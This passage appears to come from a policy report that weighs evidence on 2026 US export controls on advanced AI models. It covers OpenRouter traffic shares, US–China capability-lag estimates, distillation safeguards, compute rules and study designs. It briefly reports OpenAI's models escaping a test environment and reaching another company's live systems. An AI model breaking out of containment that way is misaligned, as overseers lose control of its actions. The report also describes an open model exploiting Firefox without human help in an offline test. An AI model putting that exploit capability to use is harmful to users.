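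Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so there was no baseline for normal use. Users also kept access to Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models, so a before-and-after comparison would measure only what Fable 5 added over the next best model. That is the right quantity for judging efficacy, but it is smaller than the effect of losing AI altogether and therefore harder to detect.

Serious attacks are too rare for an 18-day comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted attackers normally carry out 10 serious break-ins every 18 days and that a control prevents one in five. We would expect 8 break-ins during the control, but a normal period could easily have 7 or 13 by chance. An 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 21 months of data without the control, covering about 350 break-ins, and another 21 months with it in force.

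Attacks also take time to become public. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 two months after detecting it, so a count of incidents disclosed in June 2026 would partly reflect attacks made in the spring. Some incidents have nothing to do with foreign customers. In July, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anyone counting AI-driven break-ins by month would have to include this one or explain leaving it out. Nobody appears to have published a count for these weeks that could separate the effect of the order from such events.

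On 26 June, more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting. Those partners included cyber defenders, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). They form a rough comparison group, so an investigator could check whether the Americans patched flaws faster. But officials had chosen large companies and government agencies, which probably patch at a different speed anyway. The legal difference between the groups also lasted only a few days, although some partners waited longer because Anthropic was still restoring access after the controls ended.

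The GPT-5.6 preview was a better experiment in one respect, since about 20 companies had the model for 13 days while everyone else waited. But OpenAI chose those companies as trusted partners rather than at random. The other companies had never had the model, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of losing access. Fable 5 also came back on sale on 1 July, in the middle of the comparison. Companies without GPT-5.6 could then use Fable 5 instead, which would hide some of the effect of waiting.

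### Where users went

The most detailed public figures for the weeks of the shutdown come from OpenRouter, the service that passes requests to many companies' models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on an independent blog, added up the tokens in users' requests each week. Its figures for June, grouped here by type of supplier, are:

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
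|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All others | 0.2% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

The blog concludes that Z.ai's new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, took market share from Anthropic. Anthropic's share fell 3.1 percentage points after the week in which it launched and withdrew Fable 5, but its share that week was unusually high. Compared with the week before the launch, it fell only 1.5 points. Anthropic's weekly traffic still grew over the month, from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion, because OpenRouter's total traffic was growing.

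The figures don't show a move from American to Chinese models either. The five Chinese suppliers' combined share fell from 67.6% to 65.8% after the order, so Z.ai's gain came largely from other Chinese companies. The remainder went to suppliers the blog doesn't list, some of which may be Chinese.

The timing also suggests that the new model, more than the order, caused the rise in Z.ai's traffic. Users displaced by the order would probably have turned first to Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, but its traffic fell from about 63 billion tokens a day in early June to between 36 and 50 billion on each of the three days after the letter. Z.ai's traffic jumped on 16 June, the day GLM-5.2 first appears in the counts. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations notes that Z.ai and Moonshot both released strong open models at almost exactly the same time as the order. Because the releases and the order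 came within days of each other, an investigator can't separate their effects.

The blog's numbers may be unreliable. It gives Z.ai a share of zero in early June, although its own daily counts for GLM-5.1 come to more than 1% of the total. It also gives "all others" almost no share in the first two weeks, even though the platform has more than 400 models. This suggests that it calculated the early shares differently from the later ones. If only the eight listed suppliers are counted, Anthropic's share fell by about 2.2 points after the order instead of 3.1. Digital Today reports much higher totals for OpenRouter than the blog does, and slower growth in the week of the order (6% instead of 21%).

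Token counts don't reliably measure how much work a model does, since GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 used 16,000. OpenRouter's data also probably overstates how fast customers in general switch models, because its users can switch by editing a line of code, while a bank with a yearly contract can't.

### What defenders lost

Moussouris and the signatories of the open letter predicted that the order would slow down people who fix software flaws. The prediction is plausible, but the examples that support it date from before the order, so they show that a model was useful without showing how much losing it slowed anyone down. Scientific American cites Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes and tests at Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of internet traffic. Cloudflare found that Mythos could chain several minor bugs together and write code to test whether an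 attacker could exploit them.

To measure a loss, we would need to know how many flaws such companies fixed in late June and how many they would otherwise have fixed. No company seems to have published either number. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, report that businesses that had built the models into their workflows stopped mid-task. That is a loss, but nobody has quantified it, and few businesses can have built much on Fable 5 in three days.

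How much defenders lost also depends on what they used instead. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that access to all its other models would not be affected (quoted in Willison, 2026). If this included Mythos Preview, Anthropic's security partners would have lost little, because they could have kept using a model that the UK AI Security Institute considered about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Other defenders had only Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model, but they had never had Mythos 5, and Fable 5's classifiers had already been sending many of their security requests to Opus 4.8.

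Swire also describes a harm that would not appear in American records. Banks and software companies depend on partners abroad, and attackers can enter an American network through a weaker foreign one. "If major European banks go down, that hurts the United States," he said. An evaluation based only on break-ins at American organisations would miss the initial break-in abroad.

### Did the control backfire?

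The most serious criticism of the order is that it pushed customers and allies towards other suppliers, weakening the American position it was meant to protect. James Lewis makes this argument in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He argues that the order denied China very little, because China already had similar tools, and that it damaged the reputation of American companies. He writes that European and Asian customers "now look to other, less erratic sources", but gives no figures.

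Woodward and Rogoyski think even a brief cut-off might have lasting effects, as the mere possibility of losing GPS did. Countries that depend on a foreign model now have a reason to build or buy a substitute, even after access returns, because they cannot fully trust any later promise of access. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president publicly warned European governments against building on models that might be switched off overnight. They also cite an article from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, whose title includes the claim that ad hoc American controls "could help China".

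Others made similar predictions. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says countries may turn away from American AI, probably to Chinese products. By contrast, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought export controls, together with Anthropic's new defences against distillation, would make it harder for Chinese open models to catch up, according to *Anthropic Races To Defuse Trump's Fable 5 U.S. Export Curbs* (2026). The control ended too soon to test this.

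Customers who leave one American supplier have alternatives to Chinese models. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would also look at France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Chinese models also carry a political risk, since Beijing could restrict future versions.

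Defenders of the order can reply that a short pause does little harm compared with a release that nobody can take back. Some evidence suggests that the harm from the pause was small. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester judged the direct loss to be limited because businesses had not yet integrated Fable 5. FutureSearch forecast Anthropic's finances during the ban and again after it ended, and estimated that half to three-quarters of the added downside had disappeared. Its central estimate of the company's value stayed near $1.1 trillion. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus, but companies list risks in a prospectus whether or not they have lost anything.

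The second half of the reply is weaker for any hosted model, including these two, because Anthropic could still have withdrawn them later. But it could not have taken back what attackers had already learned from them.

The longer usage record gives the backfire argument little support so far, because American models began losing share on OpenRouter well before the order. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* dates the start of the Chinese models' run above 30% to early February, and in the week of the order the four most-used models were all Chinese. American models kept losing share after June, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that they had fallen from about 70% of traffic to about 30% in a year.

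A loss of 40 points in a year averages about 1.5 points every two weeks. In the two weeks after the order, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together lost 2.9 points. The order may have caused the extra 1.4-point loss, but it could also be noise, since DeepSeek alone lost 4.4 points in the week before. Price is a strong alternative explanation, since Gordon lists Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Pro at $3.48.

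The order was aimed at foreigners, so they should be leaving faster than Americans if fear of being cut off is driving customers away. But by mid-July, Chinese models handled a record 58% of the tokens American companies processed on OpenRouter. The comparison is imperfect because Americans had also lost Fable 5 for 18 days, but it suggests that cost mattered more than nationality. To test this, OpenRouter or the American developers would have to publish usage by customers' country from before June.

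This doesn't disprove the argument about allies. Governments take months or years to change suppliers and longer to build their own models, and defence ministries don't buy AI through OpenRouter. Contract renewals and public tenders in 2027 would be better evidence, especially if they showed Anthropic losing foreign government customers that OpenAI and Google kept.

### A design for next time

The best opportunity to measure comes when a developer already plans to release a model in stages. Suppose 300 hospitals, banks and utilities qualify for early access, but the developer can support only 100 new ones at a time. It could assign them by lot to three groups of 100, then admit one group first and the others four and eight weeks later. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average, which was not true of OpenAI's 20 partners or the institutions on Lutnick's list.

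Before the first group got access, all 300 would start keeping the same records, including how many serious flaws they found and how long they took to fix them. If the average repair time then fell from 30 days to 20 in the first group and from 30 to 27 among those still waiting, early access would have shortened the average repair by about seven days. That difference is also an estimate of what defenders lose when a government takes such a model away.

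Staged releases have already produced evidence of this kind. Change.org, a petition website, introduced an AI writing tool in some countries months before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this delay to show that the tool changed how people wrote their petitions but did not make the petitions more successful. An evaluation of a hacking model could miss the same difference between outputs and outcomes if it counted the flaws defenders reported instead of the ones they fixed.

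If a bank in the first group finds a flaw in a program that all the banks use, the fix also protects the banks that are still waiting, so the comparison understates the model's value. For open-source software, the model's developer could randomly select half of the programs for defenders to scan first with the new model, rather than randomising organisations.

Investigators could recruit professional security testers to stand in for real attackers, who can't be assigned to groups. They would give half the testers the restricted model and half the best available substitute, then compare how many in each group break into the same test networks. This would estimate the restricted model's marginal capability when people use it, whereas most of the 2026 tests did not involve people. The developer could also track blocked hacking requests. These are far more common than successful attacks, so a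 change would show up sooner, but the count would miss attackers who move to another model.

An emergency order leaves no time to assign access at random beforehand, but officials could still do so when they restore it. In June, Commerce had a list of more than 100 institutions that it considered safe. If it had let a randomly chosen half back in on 26 June and the rest two weeks later, it would have had a fair comparison group for the first time. About 50 organisations that Commerce had already cleared, some of them responsible for important infrastructure, would have gone without Mythos 5 for two more weeks. Officials might reasonably reject that delay in an emergency, which is a good reason to run the experiment during an ordinary release.

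## The gap between American and Chinese models as a measure of success

Officials and commentators usually use the capability lag to judge whether controls slow a rival country down over several years, because comparisons over a few weeks can't show this. The lag is the time between one country's models reaching a given level of performance and another's reaching it. It depends heavily on which tests, models and dates an analyst picks, and controls are only one of the things that affect it, so a long Chinese lag doesn't necessarily mean that American controls have succeeded, or a short one that they have failed.

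### How analysts calculate the lag

For any score on a test,

Lag = date a Chinese model first reaches the score − date an American model first reached it

Epoch AI publishes suitable scores and dates in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for a model's general ability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out on 25 March 2025 and scored 144.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking passed that mark on 25 July 2025 with 145.3, so the lag was four months.

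Two models almost never have identical scores, so the analyst has to choose which American model to count from. Qwen's score lies between those of Gemini and OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and went on sale on 16 April. Counting from o3 gives a lag of only 3.3 months. The blogger scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that either choice biases the result, and prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's scores and compare the lines.

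The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen runs from 141.9 to 148.4. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that interval covers more than five months of progress. A lag based on one pair of models could easily be wrong by two or three months.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. In July 2025 it looked like four months. Three more Chinese models, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, came out between September and December, and all scored below o3. By 1 December, o3 had been available for seven and a half months.

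### Estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI

Epoch AI has published several estimates of the gap. One compares American models with Chinese ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is similar in practice because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. A third estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, covers only hacking.

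CAISI runs its own tests. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI 2026), and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. UK AISI has also estimated the lag in hacking.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
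| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

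CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its reporting scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

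### Why the estimates differ

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The main difference was the choice of tests. In CAISI's testing, V4 Pro scored between 90% and 97% on a public set of science questions and three public maths contests, about as well as Opus 4.6 or slightly better. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

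Developers choose which results to publish, and they can tune a model to a well-known test or train it on the answers, even by accident. Easy tests also hide differences between strong models. CAISI's private tests prevent such tuning and training, and CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results. However, CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check CAISI's findings.

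The estimated gap can depend on the test, even when one organization tests a single model. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched an American model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, but only one from November 2025 on its simulated networks. It therefore estimates the gap at four to seven months.

Another difficulty is that American companies often have models they haven't released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before it went on sale. Counting from the announcement would lengthen Qwen's lag from about four months to seven, although the version OpenAI sold may have differed from the one it announced. Similarly, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post from the spring of 2026, put the gap at under two months for released models, but about six if Anthropic's then unreleased Mythos was included.

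An access restriction can make the measured lag shorter. GPT-5.6 was in limited preview for 13 days before its public release. Counting from the public release instead of the preview would make China's measured lag behind that model 13 days shorter, even if the delay had hurt Chinese developers.

A single release can also change perceptions of the gap. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that an American lead of six to twelve months might have collapsed. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, cut its estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5. But according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI also found that K3 was much worse than the best American models at writing exploits.

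Some estimates measure the gap in scores rather than months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising, and that rate has changed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later. Edwards and Emberson found open-weight models eight points behind. At 14 points a year, eight points is a lag of about seven months, but at 20 points a year it is less than five. If American progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink while Chinese models remain just as far behind in capability.

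### One observed delay and several forecasts

In late November 2026, press reports suggested that the lag might soon grow. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story, relies on unnamed sources. Two of them said that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. The model had not appeared by 26 November, and one of the two said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

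Anyone can confirm that GLM-5.5 had not been released, but the claims about its planned date and the cause of the delay rest on anonymous sources. The delay was also only a few weeks long at that point, and large models are often delayed for ordinary technical reasons. Z.ai was still releasing models, too. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

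The rest of what the reports contain is forecasts. Z.ai hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but a new American rule on computing power could delay it until early 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then not arrive until mid-2027, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026).

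A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag by less than the time added. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind American models on the day it comes out, and falls another day behind each day until the next release. With six months between releases, the lag averages 4 + 6/2 = 7 months. With twelve, it averages 4 + 12/2 = 10 months. China's overall lag would grow by less than three months if another Chinese company released a strong model in between.

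Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts that Chinese models could lag American ones by up to nine months. That would be only a month more than CAISI measured in the spring, and well within Epoch AI's range of 4 to 14 months for 2023 to 2025. Even if the forecast comes true, the increase will be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

Chinese developers may also find substitutes for models they can no longer distill. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot started copying those companies' models when OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) shows that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was only about three points behind the leading models on Epoch AI's index in October. At the recent pace, three points is about two months of progress.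 Unless Google and Meta block distillation as effectively as OpenAI and Anthropic do, better safeguards at only two companies may do little to slow Moonshot.

### The rule on overseas computing

Chinese developers had been able to rent computing power in other countries and so use American chips without importing them. The Information, cited by Cornelißen, reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such rentals.

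The rule requires an export licence to deliver American chips to a data centre outside the United States if the data centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, says in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the rule also introduces licence requirements for five countries where the risk of diversion is high. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, too. Because the licence requirement applies to shipments of hardware, Commerce doesn't have to argue that using a remote computer is itself an export, as it in effect did with Anthropic's models.

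The limit allows a developer to run models and do experiments, but not to train a new flagship model at the usual speed. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot needed about 4.2 × 10^24 calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, its model of November 2025. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. By this rough calculation, 750 H100s would take more than five months to do the same work, and Kimi K3 is a much bigger model. A developer could rent just under the limit at several sites, unless Commerce counts the sites together, but training one model across distant data centres is difficult.

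Some data centres seem to have reacted quickly. The Business Times reported that Asian operators were sounding out American customers to replace Chinese demand. How well the rule works over time will depend on inspections. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), who support chip controls, describe the Bureau of Industry and Security as short of money and modern technology. They also recount prosecutors' allegations in the server case of March 2026 that smugglers fooled inspectors by putting real labels and serial numbers on dummy servers, and that one smuggler posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

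### Which control deserves the credit?

A growing Chinese lag in 2027 would not show which measures worked, because American chip controls, the new rule on rented computing, better safeguards against distillation and limits on access to the strongest models would all have been in place at once. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the government and American AI companies tightening restrictions at the same time. Any one of these measures might have worked alone, or they might have worked only together.

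The new rule probably can't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November due date, because a model due then would have needed most of its computing before 19 November. The rule could explain a further delay, but by then both it and the safeguards would be slowing Z.ai down.

The measures also affect each other. A developer that can't copy another model's answers needs more computing power to reach the same result, and one that is short of computing power has more reason to copy. In a hypothetical case, the lag is six months with no new measures, seven with the safeguards alone, seven with the computing rule alone, and ten with both. Each measure adds one month by itself, and combining them adds two more. Dividing those two months between the measures requires an arbitrary choice.

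A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on distillation, the extraction of capabilities from American models. The Decoder saw Kimi K3's weak cyber results in July as support for this finding. That is plausible, since American safeguards block many answers about hacking and so leave developers less to distill. But Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, roughly matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. If Moonshot achieved this mainly through its own training, distillation matters less than the committee thinks.

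Chip controls are also hard to assess because some chips got past them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese models' lag in 2026 therefore measures the effect of partly enforced controls and can't show what strict ones would do.

The lag can also grow for reasons unrelated to export controls, such as faster progress by American companies. Fable 5.2, for example, scored above Epoch AI's earlier trend. Such a jump widens the difference in scores immediately and lengthens the lag later, when Chinese models reach the levels that American models reached ahead of the trend.

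The effect of the June 2026 order is far too small to detect in these figures. Even if the order had set the whole Chinese industry back by its full 18 days, Epoch AI's index would have changed by about one point at most. The confidence interval for the Qwen model in the first example is more than six points wide.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios

A projection can hold some of these factors constant and vary the others. Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In one scenario, the US government makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent computing power from large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the licences for Nvidia's H200 chips.

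| American computing as a multiple of Chinese | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times (the peak) | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

The scenarios suggest that enforcement makes the most difference in the next year or so, and that by 2030 China's own chip factories matter more. They also show that the gap alone would reveal little about how well the controls worked, since a fivefold gap in 2030 could result from lenient controls and slow Chinese production, or from strict controls and fast production.

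The model assumes strict enforcement, which is generous given the inspectors' record. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is more likely. The figures also measure computing power, not what models can do. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Despite this sevenfold difference, Chinese models have lagged American ones by a few months.

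To convert a gap in computing into months, an analyst needs to know how quickly developers learn to do the same work with less computing. Suppose the gap doubles because Chinese firms have half as much computing as they otherwise would. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, they need log 2 ÷ log 3 = 0.63 years, or almost eight months, to make up the loss. If it falls to a tenth each year, they need less than four months. Both rates are invented, but they show that the same doubling could mean a serious delay or a modest one.

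### Do controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's longtime head, and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips, when America could keep it dependent on American ones. Nvidia has a financial interest in selling chips to China, but the argument has some support. DW reports that Chinese firms have responded to the chip curbs by concentrating on open models with "good enough" technology. If GLM-5.4 does match much larger models, that would be another sign that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient.

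But Beijing has its own reasons to replace American chips and has been trying to do so anyway. Epoch AI's research also found, as Stewart reports, that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply, so self-reliance still looks distant.

Rhodium Group treats the two variables in the scenario table, American enforcement and the growth of Chinese chip production, as independent. In that case strict enforcement leaves America further ahead in 2030 at either rate of growth, by 17 times instead of 5 if production grows slowly and by 5 times instead of 3 if it grows fast. Huang's view implies that strict enforcement causes the fast growth. America would then be choosing between strict controls with fast growth and lenient controls with slow growth, and both lead to a gap of 5 times.

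Both views predict a bigger gap in 2027, so next year's lag can't settle the matter. Three kinds of data could:

- Chinese chip output, compared with forecasts made before November 2026. Output well above them would support Huang's view, especially if new investment followed the rule.
- The share of Chinese training that runs on Chinese chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to each customer, which could show how much Chinese developers still rent abroad.
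- Release dates and scores for individual Chinese developers. If those that relied on rented Nvidia chips fall behind those that already used Chinese ones, the computing rule is probably the cause. If the developers that distilled most fall behind, the safeguards are the better explanation.

The third comparison would also help with the problem of credit if the two groups of developers didn't overlap. Moonshot is in both groups, because it distilled American models and rented chips abroad.

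### Criminals and small groups

The lag between the best American and Chinese models is more useful for judging governments' access to AI than criminals'. A government may be able to use its companies' unreleased models and large data centres. Criminals can use models from either country, and those who want to avoid monitoring have to wait for a developer in any country to publish a capable model's weights.

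Small groups may not need the best model either. In an offline test, Epoch AI's researchers had the open-weight GLM-5.3 attack Firefox using security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model compromised six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help. A visitor to one of the model's web pages would have lost files from their computer. GLM-5.3 did this although it was six or seven months behind the best closed models at hacking.

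A longer Chinese lag in 2027 would help only against attacks that open-weight models can't yet carry out, because people who have already downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it. The researchers couldn't repeat the attack on Chrome, for example, but thought a stronger model might. If controls delay that model by three months, browser makers have three more months to speed up how they deliver fixes to users.
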